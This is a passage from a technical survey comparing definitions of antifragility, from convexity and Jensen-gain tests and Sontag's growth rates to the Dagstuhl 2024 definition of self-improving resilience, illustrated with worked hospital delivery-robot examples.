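| Fragile | Fat | Fat | Concave on the bad side, convex on the good | Races through empty corridors and gets stuck in packed ones |
| Fragile | Fat | Thin | Concave | Has a low top speed and gets stuck in packed corridors |
| Robust | Thin | Thin | Convex on the bad side, concave on the good | Has a low top speed and a detour that limits every delay |
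| Antifragile | Thin | Fat | Convex | Picks the quicker of corridors A and B |

The two-corridor robot belongs in the last row because no trip takes longer than 10 minutes. Taleb and Douady give a comparable example of limited losses, an insured house whose owner loses no more than the deductible as long as the insurer can pay. The robot's 10-minute limit likewise holds only while corridor B stays open.

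### A test that needs no probabilities

To detect fragility in practice, Taleb and Douady move a parameter up and down by the same amount and compare the average result with the result in the middle:

H = [f(p + Δ/2) + f(p − Δ/2)] / 2f(p)

If f measures losses, H is 1 when f is a straight line and greater than 1 when losses accelerate. Suppose the robot misses 1 delivery in a crowd of ten, 5 in a crowd of twenty and 14 in a crowd of thirty. If crowds of ten and thirty are equally common, the robot misses 7.5 deliveries on average, so H is 7.5/5 = 1.5. A manager who planned for a steady crowd of twenty would expect only 5 missed deliveries.

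Taleb and West give the example of a government that expects 9% unemployment and a deficit of 200 billion. At 8% the deficit would be 75 billion, and at 10% it would be 550 billion. The average of those two is 312.5 billion, so a forecast that treats unemployment as fixed is too low by 112.5 billion. They also advise that when a bank reports what it would lose if share prices fell by 15%, an inspector should ask for the losses at 10% and 20%. If losses grow much more between 15% and 20% than between 10% and 15%, larger falls could be far worse. They say the International Monetary Fund has used this kind of curvature in stress tests.

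The test can give the right answer about curvature even when the model is flawed. Taleb and Douady compare this to using a wrong ruler, which can show that a child is growing even though it cannot measure the child's height. They also make the much stronger claim that stress testing, expected shortfall and similar methods are "completely ineffective", but offer no head-to-head comparison to support it. Their own test detects only the curvature between the points it uses. If a robot copes perfectly with crowds of up to 25 but stops in larger ones, a test at 5, 10 and 15 will miss the problem. They recommend repeating the test over wider and wider ranges, which helps if the ranges extend far enough to include the failure.

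### Even and uneven doses

Taleb and West apply the same reasoning to cancer drugs. A doctor can give two equal doses of x, or one dose of x + λ and one of x − λ, with the same total. The difference in average response is

F(x, λ) = [f(x + λ) + f(x − λ)]/2 − f(x) ≈ (λ²/2) f″(x)

This is the Jensen gain for two equally likely inputs. (The minus sign in the published paper's approximation contradicts the paper's definition of F.) When λ is small, doubling the unevenness roughly quadruples the effect.

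Many drugs have an S-shaped response, which pharmacologists often describe with the Hill function. If the lowest effect is zero, the effect as a share of the maximum is

f(x) = xⁿ/(Cⁿ + xⁿ)

where C is the dose with half the maximum effect and n sets the steepness. For n above 1, the curve bends upward until the dose reaches

x* = C[(n − 1)/(n + 1)]^(1/n)

and downward after that. With C = 10 and n = 2, the change comes at a dose of about 5.8. Below it, two doses of 3 each have 8.3% of the maximum effect, while doses of 1 and 5 average 10.5%. Above it, two doses of 12 each have 59.0%, while doses of 10 and 14 average 58.1%. The same unevenness helps at low doses and hurts at high ones.

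Taleb and West extend this to any smooth response that rises from a floor or approaches a ceiling. Such a response must bend upward as it leaves the floor and downward as it nears the ceiling. A delivery robot's output has a floor of zero deliveries and a ceiling set by its top speed. If its deliveries rise smoothly as conditions improve, the robot can gain from variation when conditions are poor but will lose from it when it is working near its best. A hospital that already runs its robots close to full speed should therefore prefer steady conditions in its corridors.

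### Systems that grow or shrink

A response curve like this ignores what happened before each dose. The control theorist Eduardo Sontag wanted a definition for systems whose present state depends on their past, as the size of a tumour does. Sontag (2024), in *A concept of antifragility for dynamical systems*, starts with a population x that grows at a rate ρ(u) under a constant dose u, so that dx/dt = ρ(u)x. A doctor could alternate doses u and v every half day for N days, or give the average dose throughout:

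Alternating: x(N) = x(0) exp(N[ρ(u) + ρ(v)]/2)

Constant: x(N) = x(0) exp(Nρ((u + v)/2))

The patient receives the same total dose either way. By Jensen's inequality, the alternating doses leave a population at least as large as the constant dose does if ρ is convex, and at most as large if ρ is concave.

To cover other systems, Sontag defines the logarithmic rate of an output y as its long-run growth rate:

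ρ(u) = lim sup (1/t) ln |y(t, u)|, as t → ∞

On a logarithmic plot, this rate is the slope that the output eventually follows. When the rate does not depend on the starting state, Sontag calls the system antifragile for reward maximisation if ρ is convex, and for cost minimisation if ρ is concave.

The rate is easy to calculate for positive linear systems, which can describe several linked populations:

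dx/dt = A(u)x and y = cx

Here x lists the number of cells of each type, the matrix A(u) holds the rates at which they grow and change type, and c is a row of positive weights. The rates of change from one type to another cannot be negative. Sontag also requires the system to be irreducible, which means that cells of any type can eventually become any other type, perhaps through several steps. A matrix of this kind has a Frobenius eigenvalue, λ_F, a real number larger than the real part of every other eigenvalue. In the long run its term outgrows all the others, so the output has the form

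y(t) = exp(λ_F t)[κ + μ(t)]

where κ is a positive constant and μ(t) shrinks to zero. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

(1/t) ln y(t) = λ_F + (1/t) ln[κ + μ(t)]

The last term vanishes as t grows, so ρ(u) = λ_F(u). This is Sontag's first theorem.

The second theorem covers a change of dose. Suppose the patient receives dose u₁ for a fraction α of the time and dose u₂ for the rest. With several cell types, the result can depend on the order of the doses, so one cannot simply add the exponents as in the case of a single population. But if each phase is long, the mix of cell types settles into the pattern for that dose, and the switch between patterns contributes only a constant factor. That factor has no effect on the long-run rate, which is therefore

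ρ(u₁, u₂, α) = αλ_F(u₁) + (1 − α)λ_F(u₂)

Two long phases thus produce at least as much growth as the constant average dose whenever λ_F is convex.

In one of Sontag's examples, a drug moves cells from type 1 to type 2, and they gradually move back. If cells change type quickly, the growth rate is close to

ρ(u) = (bk + du)/(k + u)

where b and d are the growth rates of the two types and k compares the rate of return with the strength of the drug. Suppose type 1 grows at a rate of 1 a week, type 2 shrinks at the same rate, and k = 1. The tumour then grows at a rate of 1 with no drug, stays the same size at a dose of 1, and shrinks at a rate of 1/3 at a dose of 2. Twelve weeks at a dose of 1 leave it as it was. Six weeks without the drug and six weeks at a dose of 2 make it about 55 times larger, for the same total dose. In this model a constant dose is always better for the patient if type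 2 grows more slowly than type 1, because the rate is then convex at every dose.

The second theorem applies only when the phases are long. In this example the matrix entries change linearly with the dose, so if the doctor alternated doses much faster than cells change type, the tumour would grow almost as it does under the constant average dose.

Sontag's definition also doesn't suit every machine. A delivery robot that makes between 10 and 30 deliveries an hour for years has a logarithmic rate of zero, however the crowds vary, because its output neither grows nor shrinks exponentially. The rate is more useful for quantities that can multiply, such as the number of robots infected by malware.

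### Antifragile for whom?

In this example, uneven dosing helps the tumour and harms the patient. Sontag's two definitions distinguish the effect on the tumour from the effect on the patient, but other researchers are less careful. Taleb and West call a population of cancer cells antifragile when uneven dosing slows its growth, which is good for the patient. *Antifragility as a complex system's response to perturbations, volatility, and time* (Axenie, López-Corona and colleagues, 2023) gives tumours harmed by chemotherapy as an example of a fragile response. A tumour that shrinks under uneven dosing could therefore be antifragile in one paper and fragile in the other, even though West is an author of both.

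Variability in a machine's environment can likewise benefit some people and harm others. Suppose the two-corridor robot uses corridor A whenever the times are equal. It never enters corridor B on steady days, but on varied days it makes half its trips there, past patients who are trying to sleep. The laboratory gains two minutes a trip from the variation, while the patients lose some rest.

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) raises this problem for software agents that manage buildings and city transport. One of its research questions concerns systems that gain from variability overall by harming some of the people they serve. Ghoroghi wants minimum fairness standards fixed first, so that designers look for antifragile systems only among those that meet them. That seems right for the hospital too. Optimizing the average time per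 trip would not keep the robot out of corridor B at night, so someone has to add that rule.

### Time scales and feedback control

Engineers can also change a response curve. *Antifragility in complex dynamical systems* (Axenie, López-Corona and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the 2023 preprint, reviews applications in traffic, robotics and medicine and sorts them into three scales.

Intrinsic antifragility comes from the system's own response to its input. Roads are a standard case of the opposite, intrinsic fragility. Measurements from central London in the 1950s show delays rising ever more steeply as traffic increases, so a busy hour followed by a quiet one causes more delay than two average hours. Inherited antifragility comes from the way a system responds to signals from outside, and designers try to achieve it by building extra capacity before a disturbance arrives. Induced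 antifragility comes from a feedback controller, which measures what the system is doing and keeps correcting it. (Taleb and Douady use "intrinsic" and "inherited" differently. For them, intrinsic fragility concerns the distribution of the results themselves, and any response to an outside source is inherited.)

The review's most useful point for engineers is that a suitable controller can make a system antifragile even if the system is fragile on the first two scales. In the two-corridor example, a robot that always uses corridor A has a straight-line response, since each extra minute of delay adds a minute to the trip. The rule for choosing a corridor bends that line.

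Axenie and colleagues also stress the separation of time scales, as in a robot whose motors respond much faster than its position changes. The corridor rule similarly requires the controller to act before its information goes out of date. Suppose that on a fraction q of trips, the crowd in corridor A disperses or re-forms at random after the robot has chosen. Trips through corridor A when it looked clear then average 6 + 4q minutes instead of 6. Since the robot makes half its trips through corridor B, its overall average is 8 + 2q minutes. The rule saves an average of two minutes per trip if the crowd never changes, one minute if it changes on half the trips, and nothing if it always changes.

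The framework is broader than the convex definition it starts from. Axenie and colleagues also describe antifragility as movement to a better steady state after conditions change. A robot that goes from 20 deliveries an hour to 22 after such a change fits this description, whatever the shape of its response curve. They report that one robot controller was judged partly by how closely and quickly it followed the desired motion, and neither of these is a Jensen gain. They warn that engineers have to specify the environment, the objective and the payoff before calling a system antifragile, because a different measure of performance can reverse the conclusion.

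### Three verdicts on one robot

Such a reversal can occur in a simple case, such as a robot that can only use corridor A. Each trip takes 10 minutes in steady conditions. In varied conditions, trips take 6 minutes during half the hours and 14 minutes during the other half.

| Output | Steady | Varied, on average | Effect of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes for a sample sent at a random time | 10 | 10 | None |
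| Trips per hour of continuous work | 6 | 7.1 | Gain |
| Chance that the sample arrives within 12 minutes | 100% | 50% | Loss |

The robot makes ten trips in a fast hour and about 4.3 in a slow one, so variability raises its average number of trips per hour but leaves the average time for a sample unchanged. A laundry manager would call the robot antifragile, a surgeon waiting for a blood result would call it fragile, and both would be right.

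The choice of output matters even more when researchers measure something other than performance. *When Stress Becomes Signal* tested five arrangements of language-model agents on questions about banking risk. The researchers made the questions harder by adding contradictory, excessive, ambiguous or outdated information, and an automated judge scored the quality of the answers. Scores fell by about a third in every arrangement, from 0.83 to 0.57 for the simplest one, yet all five arrangements had a positive "distributional Jensen gap".

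The researchers calculated the gap from stress rather than quality. They used the judge's scores to estimate how much stress each arrangement had effectively experienced, then compared the spread of those estimates with the spread they had designed. A positive gap means that the estimated stress was more spread out than the designed stress. The paper makes clear that this doesn't mean any answer improved, but someone who saw only the word "Jensen" and a positive number could easily think it did.

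### Shape without height

Convexity describes only the shape of a curve, so even with a sensible output it may reveal little about performance. For example, suppose that neither the fragile robot nor the robust one can deliver anything if both corridors close.

| Corridors closed | Fragile robot | Robust robot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| One | 0 | 19 |
| Two | 0 | 0 |
| Average of none and two | 10 | 10 |
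| Jensen gain around one closure | +10 | −9 |

The robust robot does at least as well as the fragile one in every row of deliveries, but only the fragile robot has a positive Jensen gain. Once one closure stops the fragile robot, a second does no more harm, so the robot benefits when closures come in pairs with free hours in between. Taleb and West recognise that harm levels off in this way once something is "totally broken".

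Taleb and Douady's condition on the bad tail doesn't solve the problem if the variation is centred on one closure, because the fragile robot's performance is already zero there and can't fall further. A hospital would need to specify a minimum level of performance as well as the shape of the response. *Beyond Resilience* also treats convexity as insufficient on its own, but the condition it adds is improvement after a disturbance.

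### Beyond the convex range

The two-corridor robot is more plausibly antifragile, but only while corridor B stays clear. Suppose that when corridor A takes more than 15 minutes, its crowd spills into corridor B and the trip takes 40 minutes by either route.

| Time through corridor A | Average trip if B always takes 10 minutes | Average trip if B can jam |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10 minutes | 10 | 10 |
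| 8 or 12 minutes | 9 | 9 |
| 6 or 14 minutes | 8 | 8 |
| 2 or 18 minutes | 6 | 21 |

In the last column, each increase in variation helps at first, but then a further increase more than doubles the average trip. This jump can't be predicted from the first three rows.

Ghoroghi therefore includes the range in the definition. A system is antifragile to a stated kind of disturbance if its expected performance is a convex function of the disturbance's size over a stated, bounded interval. Ghoroghi distinguishes the conditional claim that the system gains as long as every disturbance stays within the interval from the unconditional claim that the gain inside the interval outweighs the expected loss outside it.

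In the corridor example, suppose 99 trips in 100 are ordinary varied trips averaging 8 minutes, and both corridors jam on the hundredth. The overall average stays below 10 minutes if the jammed trip takes less than 208 minutes, or about three and a half hours. The robot therefore still gains from variation overall if staff usually free it within an hour, but if it is stuck in a locked stairwell for a weekend, it loses far more time than it saved on the other 99 trips.

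If the robot falls down the stairs and breaks, it makes no later trips over which to average the loss. Taleb and West therefore make survival a condition of antifragility, but the curvature measured on ordinary days does not show how likely such a loss is. Engineers have to find the limit of the convex range by other means and keep the robot inside it.

Corridor A is sometimes quicker than usual, so the robot can use it on good days and avoid it on bad ones, but many disturbances, such as a power cut or a failed motor, only reduce capacity. Ghoroghi argues that no fixed rule for sharing out the remaining capacity can produce a convex response to disturbances of this kind. A sensible robot with too little battery stops delivering linen first, then routine medicines and finally urgent blood samples. Each further loss of capacity does more harm than the one before, so the response is concave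 even though the robot has chosen well.

Ghoroghi concludes that for disturbances of this kind, any convexity has to come from changes over time. The shortage might reveal that two wards can share a linen delivery, or that a ward can wait longer for its medicines than anyone had thought. If the robot keeps to the better schedule after the power returns, the gains may eventually exceed the losses from the power cut. Unlike the two-corridor robot, this one needs memory to gain from variation.

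## The view that antifragility is resilience that grows during operation

Many researchers on self-adaptive software call a robot antifragile if it copes with disturbances better the longer it runs, whatever the shape of its response curve. The two-corridor robot doesn't qualify, because it follows the same rule on its thousandth trip as on its first. The definition leaves open questions, including what has to improve, whether engineers may help, and whether one bad month disqualifies a robot that improves over the year.

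### System, environment, requirements and knowledge

Grassi and colleagues offer the most detailed model of this view. It has four parts, which they illustrate with their network of machines under attack from malware:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the malware network |
|---|---|---|
| S | The system | Computers or mobile robots of several types (the nodes), their software and the links between them |
| E | The environment | Every attack that could infect a node |
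| R | The requirements | On average, at least 95% of nodes are healthy, and each node has links to at least two others |
| M | The model, meaning what people know about S and E | The known attacks, the chance that each succeeds, the average time a node takes to heal, and the assumption that malware spreads only between nodes of the same type |

How good the network is depends on S, E and R, but how good anyone thinks it is also depends on M.

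Each part can change. A state change affects the system or its environment, for example when a known attack infects a node or a node leaves the network. A requirement change affects R, for example when a new stakeholder wants a limit on energy use. A knowledge change affects M and can happen even when the network and its surroundings stay the same.

When an attack that nobody has seen before infects a node, the state of the network changes but the knowledge in M does not, so the engineers' assessment of the network leaves out the danger. That knowledge changes later, when someone recognises the attack and adds it to M.

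Some new knowledge requires engineers to redesign the format of M. A new attack needs only a new entry, because M already has a format for describing attacks. But if the engineers discover that malware can spread between types of node, no entry can describe it, because their format assigns each piece of vulnerable software to one type. Software that revises M automatically can fill in missing entries, but it cannot easily discover that the format is wrong. Grassi and colleagues think designers can reduce this problem by building fewer assumptions into M, though this leaves many more possibilities to search.

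### A score for trust

To say that a system has improved, Grassi and colleagues need a score. Their satisfaction function, written Q_R(M), combines how close the system comes to meeting its requirements with how certain that assessment is. They give a deliberately simple version for the malware network:

Q = (1 − distance) × confidence

Confidence runs from 0 to 1, and the distance depends on which requirements the network meets:

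| Requirements met | Distance |
|---|---|
| Both | 0 |
| Healthy nodes only | 0.3 |
| Links only | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 |

They then compare two networks. One meets both requirements according to its model, but the engineers' confidence in that assessment is only 0.6, so it scores 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.6. The other meets only the requirement for healthy nodes, but the engineers' confidence is 0.95, so it scores 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. The second network ranks higher, despite meeting fewer requirements, because the engineers are more confident in its assessment.

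The score measures how far people can justifiably trust a system, which makes this result less odd. A hospital might reasonably prefer a robot with one well-understood weakness to one that seemed perfect during a week's trial. But the score can therefore rise without any change to the machine. If further tests raised confidence in the first network from 0.6 to 0.67, it would overtake the second, even though its nodes and links had not changed. Grassi and colleagues accept this. In their account, a system improves both when it comes closer to meeting its requirements and when people become less uncertain about whether it does.

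More strangely, the simple formula can raise a network's score when tests prove that it fails a requirement. Suppose engineers think, with a confidence of 0.5, that a network meets only the requirement for healthy nodes. It scores 0.35. If tests then prove that it fails the other requirement, confidence rises to 1 and the score doubles to 0.7. Grassi and colleagues say that the formula is only an illustration and that a real system would need a far more elaborate one. A better version would have to distinguish confidence that a system works from confidence that it doesn't.

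### From one release to the next

The model divides a system's life into phases. A phase begins with the release of a version that seems good enough to meet R. During the phase, malware infects nodes and they recover, but Q stays the same because M already allows for such events. A change in knowledge or requirements can alter Q, but the phase continues until Q drops below an agreed minimum. A new version then starts the next phase. Grassi and colleagues call a phase a K-phase if a knowledge change ends it and an R-phase if a requirement change does.

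With made-up scores and a minimum of 0.6, a K-phase in the malware network might go like this:

| Event | Requirements met, according to M | Confidence | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 0 begins | Both | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Engineers discover that malware spreads between types | Links only | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Phase 1 begins with a patched version | Both | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A system is antifragile, in their definition, if it goes through K-phases whose starting scores never fall:

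Q_R(M⁰) ≤ Q_R(M¹) ≤ … ≤ Q_R(Mⁿ)

Here Mⁱ is the model at the start of phase i, and R is the same throughout. The network in the table satisfies the definition so far, because 0.8 is higher than 0.7. The drop to 0.45 doesn't affect this, since the definition compares only the starts of phases.

The requirements have to stay fixed because scores under different requirements are not comparable. Suppose the new stakeholder gets a limit on energy use added to the requirements, and the engineers meet it by running the network's preventive healing less often. Infections may then spread further before anyone notices, which would make the new version worse than the old one under the original requirements, though better under the new ones. Whether the network improved would then depend on which requirements are used. Grassi and colleagues doubt that antifragility is the right word for coping well with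 new requirements, but leave the question open. A hospital that revises its requirements every year can use the definition to judge improvement only within each year.

The condition is also weaker than the accompanying description of a system that exploits changes "to continuously improve itself", because the formula uses "less than or equal to". A network that returned to exactly 0.7 after every discovery would satisfy the condition, although Taleb would say that this network only stays the same. Requiring an increase every time would be too strict, because a system with a perfect score could never qualify again. Requiring at least one increase and no decreases would fit the description better.

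A more serious problem is that the starting score may be wrong. In the table, the engineers began with a confidence of 0.7. If they had been surer of their false assumption and begun with 0.9, the same discovery and patch would have lowered the score from 0.9 to 0.8, and the network would have failed the test. The definition therefore favours engineers who start out pessimistic. One remedy is to rescore the old network using the new knowledge. The old network then scores 0.45 and the patched one 0.8, whatever the engineers believed at the start.

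The definition also doesn't require anything to go wrong. A knowledge change can come from an attack or from a better analysis of a network that is running normally. Grassi and colleagues want systems to keep learning even when their surroundings barely change. Their antifragile system benefits from what it learns, and disturbances are one source of that knowledge.

A system that releases its own new versions has to find them quickly enough. Grassi and colleagues tested this with simulated malware networks in which only about 65% of nodes were healthy on average. A program searched for a version with more than 95% healthy by removing links between nodes that ran the same software, starting with the nodes that had the most links. It never split the network or left a node with fewer than two links. The search took less than a second for networks of up to 40 nodes and about two minutes on average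 for 400 nodes. Each doubling in size made the search take 3.9 to 5.9 times as long, so if the pattern continued, 800 nodes would take roughly 8 to 12 minutes. The test measured the time needed to find one improvement and did not follow a network through successive phases.

### The Dagstuhl definition

Grassi, Mirandola and Perez-Palacin took these ideas to the Dagstuhl seminar of 28 April to 3 May 2024, which Mirandola organised with Simon Burton and Radu Calinescu. The 27 participants worked on self-adaptive software, formal methods, safety and ethics, mostly at universities, though Bosch, Continental and the electronics company Keysight also sent people. They met because autonomous systems increasingly work in places that their designers can only partly model, so the designers cannot fully establish in advance that the systems are dependable. They aimed to agree on what "resilient" and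 "antifragile" mean for such systems and to plan further research.

One working group, which included Grassi, proposed defining antifragility as a system's ability to "self-improve its resilience" while it is running. The organisers, Burton and colleagues, adopted this definition in their summary.

The prefix "self" in the seminar's definition means that the system must do the improving. If a manufacturer studies every incident involving its delivery robots and sends out better software each month, the robots cope better over time, but they are not antifragile by this definition because the manufacturer improves them. Grassi and colleagues are more lenient in their own paper, where new versions can come from engineers, the system itself or both. The two positions differ less if the system is defined to include the people who maintain it. For example, a hospital could count its robots and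 their maintenance team as one system, which does improve itself.

The group deliberately left "learning" out of the definition because a system might improve by other means, such as evolutionary algorithms, which generate many variants of a design and keep the best. A second group disagreed and concluded that learning from earlier events is what separates antifragility from resilience. The disagreement matters more for a fleet than for a single robot. If a hospital's robots tried random variations in their routes and copied whichever worked best, the fleet would improve even if no robot could determine why that route was better.

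### Antifragile without being resilient

The seminar's authors point out that, under their definition, an antifragile system need not be resilient. The definition requires resilience to increase but sets no minimum level. A robot might make 20 deliveries an hour on ordinary days but only 2 during its first corridor closure, 3 during the second and 4 during the third. It is antifragile because it improves its own resilience as it runs, but no hospital would rely on it. The robust robot, which makes 19 deliveries an hour during every closure, is resilient but not antifragile.

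This differs from Taleb, who places antifragility beyond resilience, as though a system had to be resilient before it could be antifragile. It also differs from the model of Grassi and colleagues, in which every phase begins with a version that seems good enough to meet the requirements, so the robot that manages 2 deliveries would never have started its first phase.

The seminar's definition has the advantage of separating how well a system copes now from whether it is getting better, and a buyer needs to know both. The disadvantage is that "antifragile" sounds like praise. Someone who reads it on a product sheet will probably assume that the robot already copes well, but under this definition the robot could be improving and still cope badly.

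### Growth or a target

Other groups at Dagstuhl tried to turn the definition into mathematics. One considered a robot that monitors and talks to patients in the waiting room of an emergency department, with patients served per hour as the measure of performance. The group proposed scoring the robot's resilience over a period and comparing it with the score for the next period. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the scores, antifragility between periods k and k + 1 is

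aₖ = rₖ₊₁ − rₖ

Burton and colleagues report that the group informally described antifragility as the first derivative of resilience, or the rate at which resilience changes. A robot whose resilience rises from 0.6 to 0.8 in a month has a positive rate, while one whose resilience stays at 0.95 has a rate of zero.

The group's examples of resilience scores added up the robot's responses to each disturbance, including how long it took to settle. This sum depends on how many disturbances occur. For example, if a robot takes two hours to recover from each of four disturbances in January and three hours from each of two in February, its total recovery time falls from eight hours to six even though each recovery took longer. The group therefore wanted periods long enough to contain a statistically meaningful set of disturbances.

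Another group started from control engineering and considered a team of robots that deliver documents and serve food in a hospital. Its working hypothesis was that antifragility is a kind of stability. Engineers choose a preferred level of resilience, r*, and the resilience error in period k is its distance from the observed level:

eₖ = |r* − rₖ|

A system is antifragile if an adaptation manager, the software that adjusts its controller, makes this error shrink steadily. The group treated a steadily shrinking error as equivalent to steadily growing resilience, but this is true only below the target, r*. If r* is 0.8 and the robot goes from 0.8 to 0.9, its resilience grows and so does its error. This change counts as an improvement under the derivative version but as a deviation under the stability version. A hospital might also consider it a deviation if the extra resilience came from keeping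 spare robots idle.

The group compared its condition to asymptotic stability, the property of a system that stays near its target after a small disturbance and eventually returns to it. The resemblance is loose, because neither property guarantees the other. A pendulum that swings back and forth before coming to rest is asymptotically stable, although its distance from the resting point rises and falls on the way. An error can also shrink in every period without approaching zero, as when it falls from 0.35 to 0.30 to 0.275 and keeps shrinking toward 0.25. Engineers who want to use results from control theory would have to decide whether to require that the error shrink in every period, that it approach zero, or both.

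### Whether setbacks count

The seminar's groups also differed on whether improvement must be monotone, meaning that it never reverses. The group on control required this, as does Grassi and colleagues' definition. But a group on safety described an antifragile system as one that gradually lowers risk and raises usefulness, "though not necessarily monotonically".

An example with four robots shows how much depends on this choice. It assumes that the preferred resilience is 0.95, that the requirements stay fixed, and that the same number is both the resilience score for each period and the satisfaction score at the start of each phase.

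| Robot | Scores in four periods | Never falls (Grassi and colleagues) | Error shrinks every time (control group) | Higher at the end, setbacks permitted (safety group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady learner | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learner with a setback | 0.60, 0.80, 0.75, 0.90 | No | No | Yes |
| Unchanging | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | Yes | No | No |
| Slow starter | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

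The learner with a setback finishes exactly where the steady learner does, but only the safety group's description lets it count as antifragile. The unchanging robot passes the one test that its supporters would least expect it to pass. The slow starter passes all three and is the worst robot in the table at every point. (In the full model of Grassi and colleagues, the minimum acceptable score would rule it out.)

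Setbacks are hard to avoid in practice. A robot that tries a new route to see whether it is faster will sometimes find it slower. Random variation in the disturbances will also lower scores in some periods, even if the robot's skill only increases. A strict monotone condition would therefore disqualify nearly every robot observed for long enough. It makes more sense as a design goal, or as a property that engineers prove about a model, than as a test of recorded performance. Koenig and colleagues add that participants wanted to know which of two systems is more antifragile, but a yes-or-no condition does not measure degrees of antifragility.

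### A controller that looks for controllers

Another group, inspired by nature, formalised the mechanism instead of the result. An ordinary controller responds to an expected range of disturbances by choosing among a limited range of states. The delivery robot's controller, for example, responds to blocked corridors by choosing another route. If the lifts fail, no route leads to the upper wards, so the controller has no solution. In an antifragile system, a higher controller then searches a wider range of possibilities for a new controller that can cope. It might find one that plans handovers, in which a porter carries the box upstairs and a second robot takes it from there.

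The group suggested judging such a system by how much the higher controller widens the range of possible solutions and how effectively and quickly it searches that range. Strategies in nature vary from the brute-force replication and variation of insects to the elaborate predictions of humans. Burton and colleagues report a similar idea from the group that insisted on learning. That group called antifragility a "higher-order adaptation mechanism" that moves the boundary between the states a system can survive and those that destroy it.

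Grassi and colleagues had already divided the work similarly, extending an earlier three-layer design for self-managing software. In the malware network, each node checks and heals itself at the bottom layer. The middle layer monitors the whole network and makes the nodes with the most links heal as a precaution. The top layer revises the system's knowledge and creates new plans when the existing ones are inadequate.

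A definition based on a higher controller can classify a system differently from one based on a record of improvement. A robot could have an excellent higher controller but never need it, because the lifts never fail. It would then have the ability to improve but no record of improvement. Conversely, the steady learner in the table might have improved by adjusting a single number inside its ordinary controller, without searching for a new one. The seminar's one-sentence definition refers to an ability, which favours looking at the mechanism, but the group that wrote it wanted to remain neutral about how a system becomes antifragile.

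The formalisation also does not require the new controller to keep handling old disturbances, which a hospital would want, but only to handle the new one. A robot that learned to arrange handovers but forgot how to get round a blocked corridor would still meet this requirement.

Even a successful search involves a trade-off. The same group warned that resilience and antifragility compete with performance. On a railway, for example, a tightly synchronised timetable carries the most traffic, but a looser one tolerates more delays. A hospital that wants its robots to be able to arrange handovers may have to keep a porter free who would otherwise be busy.

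### Systems that revise what they know

Seminar participants have since built software along these lines. *Antifragility via online learning and monitoring* (Scotti, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of forgetting. The paper's software manages a simulated network of 14 wireless sensors and a gateway that collects their data. It adjusts how often the sensors transmit, and at what power, to save energy.

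The software keeps a library that pairs each situation it has encountered with a policy, a rule for choosing actions. When its predictions about the network start to go wrong, it treats this as a change in the situation and checks the library for a match. If the new situation matches a stored one, the software reuses that policy. If the situation is only similar to a stored one, it starts from that policy and trains it further. If the situation is new, it trains a policy from scratch and stores the result. Scotti and colleagues modelled this design on the immune system, including the partial protection that old smallpox vaccinations gave against mpox.

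They tested the software in two scenarios. In one, an extra sensor flooded the network with traffic, disappeared and came back in a slightly different position. In the other, a central sensor failed and later returned. On average, the software used less energy than both a version that retrained every four hours and one that trained only at the start. It also spent less time training than the version that kept retraining. A manager designed by human experts used the least energy but lost more data. Starting from a similar policy sometimes helped and sometimes did not.

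These figures are averages over whole simulations. They show that storing policies can be better than constant retraining, but they don't show whether the software handled the noisy sensor better the second time it appeared than the first, which is what the Dagstuhl definition is about. Recognising a situation was also difficult. The software could not tell from the energy readings that the noisy sensor had returned, and noticed only because it was also monitoring other measures.

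Benecchi, Cardone and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Augment, Improve*, describe a system that comes closer to changing only its knowledge. Their simulated hospital robot escorts a patient to a waiting room, helps a doctor fetch equipment, then brings the patient to the doctor. The mission must succeed with a probability above 0.9, and this requirement never changes. While the robot works, a fast but imperfect model predicts whether a given setting, such as a lower speed, will meet the requirement. A slower, more accurate program checks each choice in the background. If the two disagree about whether the requirement holds, the software generates 50 similar situations, has the accurate program label them, and retrains the fast model on the results.

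The robot, the ward and the requirement stay the same, and only the model improves. In the fuller of two tests, the improved model raised the share of successful adaptations by 10 to 11 percentage points, depending on how the software chose the extra situations. In a simpler test, the gain was about 7 points. Both tests measured the gain by running the same 100 requests again after the software had learned from the ones that failed. The results are therefore good evidence that the robot handles repeated problems better, but weaker evidence about problems it has not met.

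Benecchi and colleagues mention antifragility only as related work and call their own system "self-improving". Whether it is antifragile depends on which seminar participant's definition is used. The system raises its own success rate while running, with fixed requirements, which fits the seminar's one-sentence definition if the success rate counts as resilience. But it has no higher controller that looks for a new planner or a new range of settings. If the lifts failed, it would keep the ones it has and predict more accurately that the mission would fail.

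## Definitions based on available plans, fit with the environment, network complexity and regret

Other researchers have proposed definitions of antifragility that don't fit neatly into either the convexity view or the growing-resilience view, although some borrow from them. These definitions are based on how many plans a robot has, how closely it matches its surroundings, how complex its behaviour is, or how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones. Each of these quantities can improve without improving the hospital's deliveries, and some can improve while deliveries get worse.

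### Counting plans

Mujumdar and colleagues consider systems that reach their goals by planning. A system's state is a list of statements, each true or false, such as "in the lift" or "carrying blood". A mission consists of a starting state and a goal. Each action has a precondition and an effect, and a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to the goal. A disturbance moves the system into an unplanned state, as when a new barrier leaves the delivery robot stuck halfway along a corridor.

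| | A plan has this property if | A system has this property if |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile | At some point on the way, a disturbance could leave the system with no plan to its goal | For at least one mission, every plan is fragile |
| Robust | It avoids every state in which a disturbance can occur | Every mission has at least one robust plan |
| Resilient | After any disturbance on the way, another plan still leads to the goal | For every mission, every plan is resilient |

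Under these definitions, a robot that can get round barriers on one of its routes but not on the other may not count as fragile, robust or resilient. The definitions also require a resilient plan to survive only one disturbance, so the replacement plan may lead to a barrier with no way round.

An antifragile system has to become stronger when a disturbance occurs, and Mujumdar and colleagues propose that "a system is stronger if there are more plans available". Their systems have a fixed set of actions, so new plans have to come from actions that the planner was not using before. They divide the actions into visible ones, which the planner can use, and hidden ones, which it can't. After a disturbance, the software looks for hidden actions that would help and makes them visible. Making an action visible may require preparation, such as switching on a sensor.

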